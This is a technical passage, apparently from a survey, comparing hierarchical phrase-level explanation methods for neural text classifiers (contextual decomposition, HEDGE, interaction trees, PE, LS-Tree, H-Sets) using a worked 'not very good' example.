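The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain values between 0 and 1 that control, respectively, how much old memory to keep, how much of the new material $g_t$ to store, and how much of the memory to output. The network computes each gate from the current word and from its previous output $h_{t-1}$. Contextual decomposition needs a rule for each of the three kinds of operation involved.

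Linear layers multiply their input by weights and add a constant, the bias. Multiplication by weights distributes over sums, so the current word contributes to $\beta$ if it is in the phrase and to $\gamma$ if it is not, while the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ parts of the previous output contribute to the new $\beta$ and $\gamma$ respectively. The method keeps the bias as a separate part, $\zeta$, until the next multiplication.

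**Products** are where words interact. If the two factors are $\beta_a + \gamma_a + \zeta_a$ and $\beta_b + \gamma_b + \zeta_b$, multiplying out gives nine terms, and the phrase receives three of them:

$$\beta = \beta_a\beta_b + \beta_a\zeta_b + \zeta_a\beta_b$$

Every term that contains a $\gamma$ goes to the rest, and so does the product of the two biases. Suppose a gate is the sum of 0.3 from the phrase, 0.1 from the rest and 0.5 from the bias, and the new material is the sum of 0.4, −0.6 and 0 in the same order. The product is 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18. The phrase receives 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the rest receives the remaining −0.50.

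**Activations** are the curved functions, such as tanh, that bend a sum after the network has computed it. A curve does not divide neatly between the parts of its input, so Murdoch and colleagues average each part's effect over all orders of adding the parts, as the Shapley value does for words. Starting with the bias, which they found worked better, this gives

$$\beta' = \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\gamma+\zeta) - \sigma(\gamma+\zeta)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\zeta) - \sigma(\zeta)\bigr]$$

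where $\sigma$ is the activation function. There are never more than four parts, so there are few orders to average.

In the phrase "used to be my favorite", the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four methods Murdoch and colleagues compared it with rated "favorite" negative or neutral. They also measured the interaction in a negation by subtracting the scores of the negating word and the negated phrase from the score of the whole expression. Since $\beta$ is a list of numbers, it can also be used to compare phrases. The nearest neighbours of the interaction in "not bad" included those in "never dull" and "never fails".

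Jin and colleagues point out that the surrounding words still affect the score. One reason is that the activation rule contains $\gamma$. If a phrase supplies 1 to a tanh with no bias and the rest of the text supplies 0, the phrase receives 0.76. If the rest supplies 2, the phrase receives 0.40, because the curve has already flattened. Other words also affect the score through the output gate $o_t$, which is computed from all the words read so far and multiplies the phrase's part. Murdoch and colleagues left this gate whole because splitting it did not improve their results.

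The two parts always add up to the network's actual value, even if the method assigns too much to one and too little to the other, so checking the sum cannot reveal a wrong division. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words as a source of error in the method.

### Extending the rules to other networks

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extends contextual decomposition to convolutional networks and other architectures. The original rules performed poorly on deep image classifiers and gave very large scores to irrelevant regions, so the paper changes two of them.

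The first change divides the bias $b$ of each layer between the phrase and the rest in proportion to the size of their contributions:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b$$

The second change concerns ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The phrase now receives $\text{ReLU}(\beta)$, as if nothing else were there, and the rest receives the difference between the ReLU's actual output and that amount. For example, if the phrase supplies 1 and the rest −3, the ReLU outputs 0, so the phrase receives 1 and the rest −1. Averaging over orders would have given them ½ and −½.

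These rules assign every bias in full to a phrase that covers the entire text, so the score at the root of a tree equals the model's raw output. One decomposition takes about as much computation as running the model once. The two changes made little difference on the small networks that Singh and colleagues used for film reviews and handwritten digits.

The new activation rule does not contain $\gamma$, but the bias rule still does. If the phrase contributes 1 to a layer with a bias of 1, its part after adding the bias is 2 when the rest contributes nothing, 1.5 when the rest contributes 1, and 1.25 when the rest contributes 3. The phrase's part also depends on context through max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. The extended method finds the position with the largest value for the full text and takes the phrase's part at that position, so a stronger word elsewhere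 can reduce that part to zero.

Transformers need further rules. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) added rules for layer normalisation and for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, and applied them to a recurrent network with a single attention component. For full transformers, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) computes attention scores from the phrase's parts alone, converts them to weights with softmax, and multiplies those weights by the phrase's part of the values. It assigns everything else to $\gamma$.

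Their softmax step makes the phrase's part depend on the length of the text. In the first attention layer, words outside the phrase have a phrase-only score of 0, which softmax turns into a positive weight. If the scores within a two-word phrase are also close to 0, the phrase gets half of the attention in a four-word text but only a tenth in a 20-word text. Hsu and colleagues use the method to find which attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) a model needs for a task. To do this, they split the activity of internal components instead of the words of the input.

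### Sampling and occlusion

Jin and colleagues define the quantity they want before choosing a way to compute it. The context-independent importance of a phrase is the average effect of masking it, taken over all the texts in which it could appear:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\,s(x) - s(x \setminus p) \;\big|\; p \subseteq x\,\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the model's raw score for a class and $x \setminus p$ is the text with the phrase masked. Real texts are a poor source for this average, because most long phrases occur only once. Sampling and occlusion replaces them with variations on the text being explained:

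1. Train a language model on the classifier's training texts, so that it can fill gaps using the words on both sides.
2. Remove the $N$ words closest to the phrase and let the language model fill the gaps. Repeat this $K$ times to get $K$ versions of the text, $\hat{x}^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{x}^{(K)}$, all containing the phrase.
3. Run the classifier on each version twice, once as it stands and once with padding tokens in place of the phrase.
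4. Average the differences:

$$\phi(p) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl[s\bigl(\hat{x}^{(k)}\bigr) - s\bigl(\hat{x}^{(k)} \setminus p\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The main tests used 20 samples and replaced 10 words, so each phrase takes 40 runs of the classifier, and a complete tree for a 20-word sentence takes about 1,500. The method doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. Results improved as $N$ grew and then levelled off, and filling the gaps with sampled words worked much better than using padding.

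To score "very good" in the invented review, the language model would replace "not". The phrase changes the output by 0.9 when there is no negation before it and by −0.2 when there is. If half of the samples contain a negation and the others a neutral word, the phrase scores 0.35. If only one sample in ten contains a negation, it scores 0.79. The score is therefore an average over likely contexts, not the effect of the phrase without any context, and it depends on the language model as well as the classifier. Comparisons between two classifiers should use the same language model for both.

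The independence is also only approximate, because words further away stay in the text and influence both the classifier and the words that the language model chooses. Jin and colleagues note that in long texts, removing the phrase may hardly change the output if there is plenty of other evidence outside the replaced region. They suggest using Shapley values instead of simple masking in such cases.

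Sampling and contextual decomposition applies the same idea inside the network. It keeps the split into $\beta$ and $\gamma$ but changes the rule for activations. The program runs the classifier on the sampled texts, records the input $h$ that reaches each activation, and averages the effect of removing the phrase's part:

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[\sigma(h^{(k)}) - \sigma(h^{(k)} - \beta)\bigr]$$

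The original rule averaged the phrase's effect in the actual text and its effect with the other words' part set to zero. The new rule uses only the phrase's effects in the sampled texts. It treats products in an LSTM the same way, which reverses the original choice to exclude the phrase's interactions with other words from its score. In the earlier example with a gate of 0.9, contextual decomposition assigned all those interactions to the rest and gave the phrase 0.32. The layer-wise method includes them, so it would give the phrase 0.18 in that context and then average over the sampled contexts.

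The layer-wise method has to be adapted to each type of network. For transformers, Jin and colleagues did not split the softmax function, and for short phrases they treated the normalising constants as fixed. In their comparisons with human phrase ratings, sampling and occlusion performed about as well as the layer-wise method on LSTMs and better on BERT. It is also much easier to implement, so there is little reason to prefer the layer-wise method.

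### Running the model on the phrase alone

A much cheaper way to remove the context is to give the classifier only the phrase. HEDGE, the tree-building algorithm in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, scores a span this way. It takes the probability of the class $\hat{y}$ that the model predicted for the full text and subtracts the highest probability among the other classes:

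$$\psi(\text{span}) = f_{\hat{y}}(\text{span}) - \max_{y' \neq \hat{y}} f_{y'}(\text{span})$$

A positive score means that the model would predict the same class from the span alone. Suppose a model outputs the probability of "favourable" minus the probability of "unfavourable". The full review is unfavourable, so "very good" scores −0.9, and the whole review scores 0.4. Scoring each node takes one run of the model, so a 20-word sentence takes 39 runs.

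Jin and colleagues included a similar score as a baseline called Direct Feed, which uses the model's output for the phrase without subtracting the output for another class. For BERT, they blocked the model's attention to every word outside the phrase. When there are two classes, HEDGE's margin is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, so it ranks phrases as $p$ does. With three or more classes, the margin can distinguish phrases that have the same $p$. If two phrases both give the predicted class a probability of 0.4, but the strongest other class has 0.5 for one phrase and 0.3 for the other, their margins are −0.1 and 0.1.

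Neither score subtracts the model's output for an empty text. If a model assigns "favourable" a probability of 0.6 when everything is masked, a word that has no effect would still get a margin of 0.2.

The more serious risk is that a classifier trained on sentences may behave strangely on fragments. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on ordinary reviews plus isolated words with reversed labels, so that "good" alone counted as unfavourable. The model's accuracy on reviews did not suffer, but the correlation of Direct Feed's word scores with reference values fell from 0.68 to −0.38, while those of both sampling methods stayed above 0.60. Direct Feed's scores correctly reflected how the model treated isolated words, but that behaviour was irrelevant to its predictions on reviews. The sampling methods avoided this problem because they always put words around the phrase. HEDGE's node score would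 presumably fail in the same way at the bottom of a tree, where the spans are single words. The HEDGE paper does not compare the score with Direct Feed.

A classifier like this would only be trained deliberately, but the experiment shows that good performance on full texts does not guarantee good performance on fragments. The risk is smallest for models trained on many short phrases.

### Integrated directional gradients

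Sikdar and colleagues proposed a gradient-based alternative in 2021. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, gives a full account of the method and applies it to a BERT model that detects hate speech. It begins with a set $M$ of groups worth scoring, which are the phrases in a grammatical parse of the sentence. For a group $S$, let $z_S$ be the change from the baseline to the input for the words in $S$, with zeros for all other words. The method measures the slope of the output in that direction and averages it along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$:

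$$\text{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\cdot\frac{z_S}{\|z_S\|}\,d\alpha$$

It then turns these averages into shares of 1, called dividends, and scores a group by adding up the dividends of all the groups inside it, including its own:

$$d(S) = \frac{|\text{IDG}(S)|}{\sum_{T \in M}|\text{IDG}(T)|}, \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; T \in M} d(T)$$

In the invented review, the groups are each of the three words, the phrase "very good" and the whole text. Their dividends are 0.48 for "not", 0.06 for "very", 0.16 for "good", 0.15 for "very good" and 0.16 for the whole text. "Very good" scores 0.36, the sum of the unrounded dividends for "very", "good" and "very good". The whole review scores 1, as every text does.

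The scores cannot be negative, and a group can never score less than its parts combined. Ballestero Ribó explains that the scores represent how much information the model uses, not which class that information favours. A display can show which class is favoured by giving each score the sign of $\text{IDG}(S)$. But requiring a group to score at least as much as its parts combined is an odd fit for negation, where one word cancels the effect of others.

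The name "dividend" comes from the Harsanyi dividend, a concept in cooperative game theory. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) gives its formula, which is the same as the formula for the Möbius coefficients in the section on removing words. The Harsanyi dividend for "very good" is 0.3.

The dividends of integrated directional gradients are a different quantity. The slope in the direction $z_S$ is the sum, over the words in $S$, of each word's slope times its distance from the baseline, all divided by the length of $z_S$. Averaging along the line turns each term of the sum into an integrated-gradients score:

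$$\text{IDG}(S) = \frac{1}{\|z_S\|}\sum_{i \in S}\text{IG}_i$$

Every score in the tree therefore depends only on first-order scores and on the distances between the word embeddings and the baseline. The additive model with the same integrated-gradients scores for the review would get the same tree, even though its words don't interact. The method satisfies non-additivity as Jin and colleagues state it, but its phrase scores contain no information about interactions beyond what is in the word scores.

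One of the properties that Ballestero Ribó sets out to prove also fails. The property is that a word that never affects the output does not change the score of any group it joins. Suppose that a model responds only to "good", the text is "the good", and each word is represented by one number at distance 1 from the baseline. Then "good" scores 0.59 and "the good" scores 1. The proof omits the length of $z_S$, which grows when the irrelevant word joins, and the extra dividend that the larger group brings.

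*H-Sets* adapted the method to images in 2026, using groups of interacting pixels instead of phrases. It takes the absolute value of the slope at each point before averaging rather than after, so slopes of opposite sign along the line no longer cancel and the formula above no longer applies.

| Score for "very good" in "not very good" | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | 0.32 |
| Masking the phrase in the actual review | −0.2 |
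| Sampling and occlusion, negation in half the samples | 0.35 |
| Sampling and occlusion, negation in a tenth of the samples | 0.79 |
| Phrase alone | 0.9 |
| Integrated directional gradients (share of 1) | 0.36 |

### When the tree uses one score and displays another

Most of these scores can label any tree, including one built with a different score. HEDGE uses the Shapley interaction index to choose where to split the text, but labels each node with the margin of its span alone. With the invented model's outputs for each phrase alone, subtracting the scores of "very" and "good" from that of "very good" gives 0.3. The Shapley interaction index for the same two words is 0.2, because it also takes into account inputs that contain "not". In a longer text, the two numbers could have opposite signs, and a split that looks wrong from the displayed scores may be correct by the algorithm's criterion.

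Singh and colleagues use contextual decomposition both to build their trees and to score the nodes, but the two steps use different quantities. Their algorithm extends a phrase by one neighbouring word at a time and ranks the possible extensions by how much they raise the score, while each node displays the score itself. If we use phrase-alone outputs in place of contextual decomposition, extending "very" to "very good" raises the score by 0.9, but extending "good" to "very good" raises it by only 0.3. Singh and colleagues call this rise an interaction score, but it includes the added word's own effect. A word with a strong effect of its own can therefore join a phrase early without interacting with it.

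Other trees are built without using the model to group the words. Ballestero Ribó takes the phrases from an automatic parser. Jin and colleagues used the parse trees supplied with their film-review data, but for a task that had no such trees, they grouped words with the algorithm of Singh and colleagues. A parse tree has the advantage that every node is a phrase people recognise. But its shape would be the same for any model given the same sentence, so only the numbers at its nodes can explain the prediction.

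## Building the tree

A 20-word sentence has 190 spans of two or more consecutive words, and a tree that joins two neighbouring groups at a time contains only 19 of them. There are about 1.8 billion such trees. If groups that aren't neighbours can also be joined, there are about 8 × 10²¹. No algorithm compares all of these trees. The methods below make whichever choice looks best at each step and never revise it, so an early mistake affects the rest of the tree.

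### Growing phrases one word at a time

Agglomerative contextual decomposition, the algorithm of Singh and colleagues, extends phrases outward from single words:

1. Score every word with contextual decomposition and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the top group from the queue, along with any others close to it (a setting fixed at 90% for text), and add them to the tree.
3. For each group just added, form new candidates by attaching the next word on the left or on the right.
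4. Put the candidates in the queue, ranked by how much each one's score exceeds that of the group it came from.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree covers every word.

A 20-word text has 210 unbroken spans, counting single words. A program that stores its results therefore has to calculate at most 210 scores, which takes about as much computation as running the model 210 times.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with the phrase "not very good", and their drawing joins "very" to "good" before adding "not". The steps work with any phrase score, so we can run them on the invented model's outputs for each phrase alone. "Good" has the highest score in the queue, 0.6. Extending it to "very good" adds 0.3, which is more than the scores of "very" (0) and "not" (−0.2), so "very good" is the first phrase formed.

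That result assumes the scores measure favourability. The model predicts "unfavourable". If the scores measure support for that class instead, every sign reverses. "Not" then comes first in the queue with a score of 0.2, the algorithm builds "not very", and "very good" is not added to the tree. The ranking uses signed scores, so the shape of the tree depends on which class the scores describe.

### Splitting at the weakest interaction

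HEDGE, from *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, works from the top down:

1. Start with the whole text as a single span.
2. For every place where a current span could be cut, calculate the Shapley interaction index between the two pieces, using only the neighbouring spans as context.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. Give each of the two new spans a node score.
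5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until only single words remain.

A 20-word text has 19 possible cuts at the first step, 18 at the second and so on, for a total of 190. With two neighbours, each cut needs up to 16 outputs, so the text needs at most 3,040 model runs. The real number is lower because many cuts share outputs and early cuts have fewer neighbours.

At the first cut there are no other spans, so the interaction is the output for the whole text, minus the outputs for the two pieces, plus the output for the empty text. For "not | very good" this is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.9 + 0 = −1.1, and for "not very | good" it is −0.8. The paper's formula takes the signed minimum, and Ju and colleagues note that the interaction score is calculated without taking an absolute value, so "lowest" seems to mean the most negative number, here −1.1, rather than the one closest to zero.

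However, HEDGE measures the output for the class that the model predicted, which here is "unfavourable". The interactions are therefore 1.1 and 0.8, and the lowest is at "not very | good". Choosing by size gives the same cut. The resulting tree differs from the one in the first section:

```
not very good   −0.4
├── not very    −0.2
│   ├── not     −0.2
│   └── very     0
└── good         0.6
```

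HEDGE keeps strongly interacting words together for as long as possible, which suits set phrases better than negations that apply to a complete phrase. In "not very good", most readers would probably say that "not" reverses "very good", but HEDGE rejects the tree that splits the phrase there because the interaction between the two parts is so strong.

In other texts, using the signed interaction instead of its absolute value changes the tree. In the earlier model, "bad" or "awful" alone brings the output to −0.995, and both together bring it to −1.000. If the text also contains "film", which has no effect, the interaction for the predicted class is −0.99 at "bad | awful film" and 0 at "bad awful | film". The signed minimum separates the two adjectives and groups "awful" with "film". Choosing the smallest absolute value would split off "film" first. The printed formula thus cuts at a strong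 redundancy before it cuts where there is no interaction, which contradicts the paper's description of cutting where the interaction is weakest.

### Merging neighbours by interaction density

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Hierarchical Linguistic Interactions in DNNs*, introduced interaction trees, which also appear in the conference paper *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The algorithm starts with single words, merges the two neighbouring groups with the highest interaction density, and repeats this until one group remains. For neighbours $a$ and $b$, the density is

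$$r(a,b) = \frac{|B_{ab}|}{|B_{ab}| + |B_{a'a}| + |B_{bb'}| + |\phi_a| + |\phi_b|}$$

Here $B_{ab}$ is the interaction between the two groups. For two words, it equals the Shapley interaction index. $a'$ and $b'$ are the next groups to the left and right, and $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are the Shapley values of $a$ and $b$, each calculated with the other absent. In the review, "very good" has a density of 0.2/0.45 = 0.44 and "not very" has a density of 0.1/1.1 = 0.09, so "very good" forms first.

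The interactions at the joins of this tree add up to the difference between the output for the whole text and the sum of the outputs for its single words, so a reader can see how much of that difference arises at each join. The whole review has an output of −0.4 and its single words add up to 0.4, a difference of −0.8. The join of "very" and "good" contributes 0.2 to this difference, and the join of "not" and "very good" contributes −1.0.

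The method can also divide the −1.0 into two parts. Interactions that involve words from both sides of the join contribute −1.1. The remaining +0.1 arises because "not" weakens the interaction inside "very good", which is 0.3 when "not" is absent but only 0.2 on average.

Density is a questionable guide to importance because it measures an interaction relative to the words' own effects. Two words with an interaction of 0.01 and no other effect have a density of 1, so the method would join them before "very" and "good". The method can also take thousands of model runs for a single pair of words, because Zhang and colleagues estimate Shapley values from random samples and needed at least 1,000 samples before repeated estimates agreed.

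### Merging groups wherever they stand

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, drop the adjacency rule. Their algorithm, which they had first described in the 2022 preprint, has four steps:

1. Make each word a group, and score it with an ordinary attribution method.
2. For every pair of groups, measure how much removing one changes the score of the other.
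3. Merge the pair with the largest change, whether or not the groups are neighbours, and score the new group.
4. Measure the new group's interaction with each remaining group, and return to step 3 until one group is left.

When the attribution method is leave-one-out, the interaction between two groups doesn't depend on how the other words are grouped, so existing scores stay valid after a merge. A text of $n$ words needs $(n-1)^2$ interaction scores, or 361 for 20 words. Each takes about three model runs.

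With LIME, drawing new samples for every pair would be too slow and would make the scores unstable, so the program draws 2,000 masked versions of the text once. To score one group without another, it refits the linear function using only the samples that lack the other group, about half of them. Ju and colleagues limit these trees to ten layers to save time, so in a longer text many groups never join.

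In the review, "not" and "good" have the largest change in leave-one-out score, 2.2, and merge first. "Very" then joins them with an interaction of only 0.2, because it makes little difference to the output once "not" and "good" are both present:

```
{not, very, good}   −0.4
├── {not, good}     −0.5
│   ├── not         −0.2
│   └── good         0.6
└── very             0
```

If only neighbours can merge, the same scores mean that "not" and "very" merge first, because their score is 0.4 and the score for "very" and "good" is 0.2. The reversal then appears at the top of the tree, where "not very" merges with "good" with an interaction of 1.6.

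### Faster searches

*PE*, short for Poincaré Explanation, tries to speed up the search for scattered groups. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, combine the effect of masking words with distances in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially away from the centre, much as branches multiply in a tree. The method works as follows:

1. Train two projections of the model's word representations into hyperbolic space. One places texts near a point representing their class. The other places words so that their positions reflect a grammatical parse, with words deeper in the parse further from the centre.
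2. Calculate a weight for each pair of words.
3. Join the pair with the lowest weight, add the new group to the queue, and repeat.

The weight for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$e_{ij} = -\bigl[f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i,j\})\bigr] + \alpha_1 d_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_2(r_i + r_j)$$

where $f$ is the output for the predicted class, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the words in the class-based projection, and $r_i$ is the distance of word $i$ from the centre in the grammatical one. The settings $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ control how much the distances count.

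The bracket measures the effect of masking both words together, not their interaction. If we ignore the distances, masking "not very" reduces the support for "unfavourable" by 1.0, masking "not" and "good" reduces it by 0.4, and masking "very good" reduces it by 0.2, so "not very" joins first. It also joins first in the additive model from the first section, where the reductions are 0.64, 0.49 and −0.31, even though the words in that model don't interact. The tree groups words that jointly support the prediction, and a reader could easily mistake this grouping for evidence that the words interact.

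Chen and colleagues also claim to prove that their procedure finds the tree with the lowest total cost. To compute the cost, they multiply each pair's weight by the number of words under the node where the pair first meets, then sum the products. The proof fails even for three words whose pairs have weights of 1, 2 and 3. Joining the pair with weight 1 first costs 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 17, while joining the pair with weight 3 first costs 15. This cost function suits similarities, where a high value should bring words together early, but the weights in *PE* behave like distances. The procedure may still build useful trees, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

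In the published timings, *PE* took 2.2 seconds per text on Yelp reviews averaging 256 words, compared with 16.2 for the leave-one-out version of Ju and colleagues' method, 20.4 for the LIME version and 70.3 for HEDGE. These times make *PE* about nine times as fast as the LIME version, although the paper's text gives a factor of six. Users have to train the two projections first, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

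Their comparison of growth rates gives $n^2 \log n$ for building a tree with *PE* and $n^3$ for HEDGE and for Ju and colleagues, who count only about $n^2$ interaction scores. Both figures for Ju and colleagues can be right, because searching all the stored scores again at every step takes about $n^3$ comparisons. Comparing two stored numbers takes much less computation than running the model, and a sorted queue would reduce the search to $n^2 \log n$, the same rate as in *PE*.

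In *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) save time by not examining every interaction. Their method, HETSG, first finds an important position in the text and then determines in which direction it interacts. They report that it was more efficient than every method they compared it with, across six datasets and three models. But a search that starts from important positions could miss words that matter only in combination, like the inputs of the exclusive-or network, whose first-order scores were zero.

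### Taking the tree from a parser

*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) avoids the search by using a constituency parse, a tree of grammatical phrases. It then gives each word a score, choosing the scores so that their sums at the tree's nodes match the model's outputs with the least total squared error. If the sum for a phrase differs greatly from the model's output for it, the words must interact.

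For the parse in which "not" modifies "very good", the best-fitting scores are −0.575 for "not", −0.025 for "very" and 0.575 for "good". They add up to 0.55 for "very good", where the model gives 0.9, and to −0.025 for the whole review, where the model gives −0.4. The model combines words non-additively in both places, with an output above the sum for "very good" and below it for the whole review. A binary parse of a 20-word sentence needs 39 phrase outputs, far fewer than the other methods need.

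Zhang and colleagues measured how closely a model's own groups match a parser's phrases. They compared their interaction trees with automatic parses, using an F1 score that is 100% when both trees contain the same phrases. They trained five models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. BERT's trees scored 40%, and the other four models' trees scored between 4% and 17%. Random trees scored 15%, and a trivial rule that always branches to the right scored 60%. On a sentiment task, BERT's trees scored 20%.

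Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' logic differs significantly from human knowledge. The low scores could also come from their density rule, which can favour unimportant pairs of words. Either way, a parse tree is a poor substitute for a tree based on the model's interactions, even in a task about grammar.

| Method | How it forms groups | Work for a 20-word text |
|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | Adds one neighbouring word | At most 210 phrase scores, about one run each |
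| HEDGE | Splits spans | 190 possible cuts, up to 16 runs each |
| Interaction trees | Merges neighbours | Thousands of runs per pair |
| Ju and colleagues, leave-one-out | Merges any two groups | 361 pairs, about three runs each |
| *PE* | Merges any two groups | 190 pairs at the start, plus two trained projections |
| *LS-Tree* | Uses a parse | 39 phrase outputs |

### One review, three trees

Three words allow three binary trees, and the rules above produce all of them from the same eight outputs.

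| Rule | First group in "not very good" | Numbers behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, neighbours only, by size | very good | 0.2 against 0.1 |
| Interaction density | very good | 0.44 against 0.09 |
| One word at a time, favourable class | very good | Gain of 0.3 over "good" |
| One word at a time, unfavourable class | not very | "Not" leads with 0.2 |
| Change in leave-one-out score, neighbours only | not very | 0.4 against 0.2 |
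| HEDGE's first cut | not very | Cut at 0.8, not 1.1 |
| *PE*, ignoring distances | not very | 1.0 against 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Change in leave-one-out score, any two words | not, good | 2.2 against 0.4 and 0.2 |

The trees measure different things because the Shapley interaction index averages over contexts, while the leave-one-out scores describe only the full review. Neither tree is an error, but a single tree presented as the way a model composed its prediction also reflects the choice of rule. Building a second tree with a different rule is an easy way to check which groups depend on that choice.

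### Splitting against merging

The table lists the Shapley interaction index twice, with different results. Merging words with the index groups "very good", but HEDGE, which uses the index to split the text, keeps "not very" together. Merging starts with pairs of words, while splitting starts with pieces that together make up the whole text.

The HEDGE paper argues that splitting is more accurate than merging. A merging algorithm starts at the bottom level, which has the most groups and therefore the largest errors in the estimated interactions. It builds every later group on those estimates, so the errors accumulate and the larger phrases become less reliable.

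HEDGE's shortcut shows where such errors come from. With 20 single words and two neighbours per pair, the estimate leaves out the other 16 words. At the first cut there are no other spans to leave out, so the calculation is exact. This is a sound reason to split rather than merge when using that shortcut, but it does not apply to every scoring method. For example, the leave-one-out scores of Ju and colleagues use the full text as context at every level, so they have no comparable error at the bottom of the tree.

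The published evidence for splitting is also limited. The paper reports that merging performed worse, but its appendix illustrates this with only one negative review, "a waste of good performance". For an LSTM, merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree, while splitting kept "waste of good" as an intermediate phrase. The tree from splitting is more informative about how "waste" overrides "good", but one example can't show how often splitting has this advantage.

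Splitting also has a weakness, because the first cut constrains every group below it. If that cut separates two related words, they appear together only in the root. After an early merging error, the remaining words can still be grouped with each other. The first cut also depends on the output for a fully masked text, which may be arbitrary for the reasons given earlier.

Splitting also needs the adjacency rule. A 20-word text can be cut in two at only 19 places, but there are 524,287 ways to divide its words into two groups if the words in a group don't have to be adjacent. Merging without the rule starts with just 190 possible pairs, so methods that allow scattered groups tend to build the tree from the bottom up.

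### The adjacency rule

Tasks that compare two texts provide the clearest case against the rule. In Ju and colleagues' buffet example, BERT predicted that one sentence entailed another. Their tree first joined "Buffet" in one sentence to "buffet" in the other. "Buffet" had a high LIME score, which fell sharply when they removed "buffet". Two rows further up, the tree joined "has a" to "available". These groups suggest that the model matched the subjects of the two sentences and then matched having something with its being available.

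Under the adjacency rule, every group is an unbroken span, so a group that contains both "has a" and "available" must also contain every word between them. Such a group is long and crosses from one sentence to the other, and readers can't tell from its score which of its many words interacted. In the preprint's tree built with this rule, the two expressions join only when the whole input becomes one group.

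Single sentences can have the same problem. In a positive review about a band whose courage in the face of official repression is inspiring, Ju and colleagues' method joined "courage" to "is inspiring" and left out the negative-sounding words in between. If groups had to be made of adjacent words, any group linking the two would have to include "repression". Ju and colleagues also report that allowing scattered groups consistently improved their results in deletion tests on both datasets.

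The main argument for requiring unbroken spans is readability, and Ju and colleagues concede that such spans match the way people read. Their own trees are difficult to draw because the branches cross, so they show only the newly merged group in each row. A short group such as "Has a … available" is still easy to understand, but nine words scattered over two sentences are not. The highest of 190 noisy scores is also more likely to be high by chance than the highest of 19, so methods that estimate interactions by sampling should produce more accidental groups without the rule.

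Zhang and colleagues tested whether considering only neighbouring groups loses much. At each merge, they checked whether any non-neighbouring pair had a higher density than the pair their algorithm chose. For BERT on film reviews, this never happened in the first three merges and happened in 3% of cases in the fourth and fifth. For an LSTM, the rate reached 19% at the third merge.

However, the comparison favours neighbours, because the formula divides by interactions with up to four surrounding groups for a distant pair, compared with two for neighbours. In the review, "not" and "good" interact five times as strongly as "very" and "good", but the same calculation gives both pairs a density of 0.44, so the test would not count "very good" as a mistake. BERT's low error rates are therefore consistent with strong distant interactions that the formula discounts.

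The rule is a reasonable compromise for a short review because it keeps the tree readable. But it hides the interactions that a reader most needs to see in entailment, question answering and other tasks where the model has to relate two passages.

### Sets of pixels from Hessians

Images need a different restriction, since pixels have no reading order. *H-Sets* uses an image-segmentation model, Segment Anything, to divide a picture into regions, and then builds groups of pixels inside them:

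1. In a region, take the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score as the starting point.
2. Calculate its second derivatives with all other pixels, and keep those above a threshold.
3. Add these pixels to the set, strongest first, until it reaches a size limit.
4. If the set is still too small, continue from the pixel that interacts most strongly with the starting point.
5. Repeat in other regions, up to a standard total of five sets.

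The method uses the regions only for grouping, not for calculating the derivatives. Another segmentation method can replace Segment Anything, and the paper also tests a version without segmentation. The output is a flat list of sets rather than a tree that combines them into larger groups.

The procedure is easy to apply to words. With the review's second derivatives and the class "unfavourable", it starts from "not", which has the highest first-order score, and adds "good", which has the strongest interaction with "not", at 1.1. A size limit of two stops it there, with the same group that Ju and colleagues' method forms. For the class "favourable", it starts from "good". The interaction with "not" is now −1.1, which fails the signed threshold, so it adds "very" instead. A version for text could use grammatical phrases in place of image regions, but that would bring back a form of the adjacency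 rule.

The search grows large sets from pairs, which assumes that if a group of features interacts, every smaller combination of them does too. This is true of a function as a whole, but at a particular input the second derivative for a pair can be close to zero because the model is saturated. The search would then stop too early.

### What a binary tree cannot show

Any two groups in a tree are either separate or one inside the other. "Not good" and "very good" both describe real interactions in the invented model, but they overlap on the word "good", so no tree can contain both. Dropping the adjacency rule allows a tree to include "not good", but only if it leaves out "very good".

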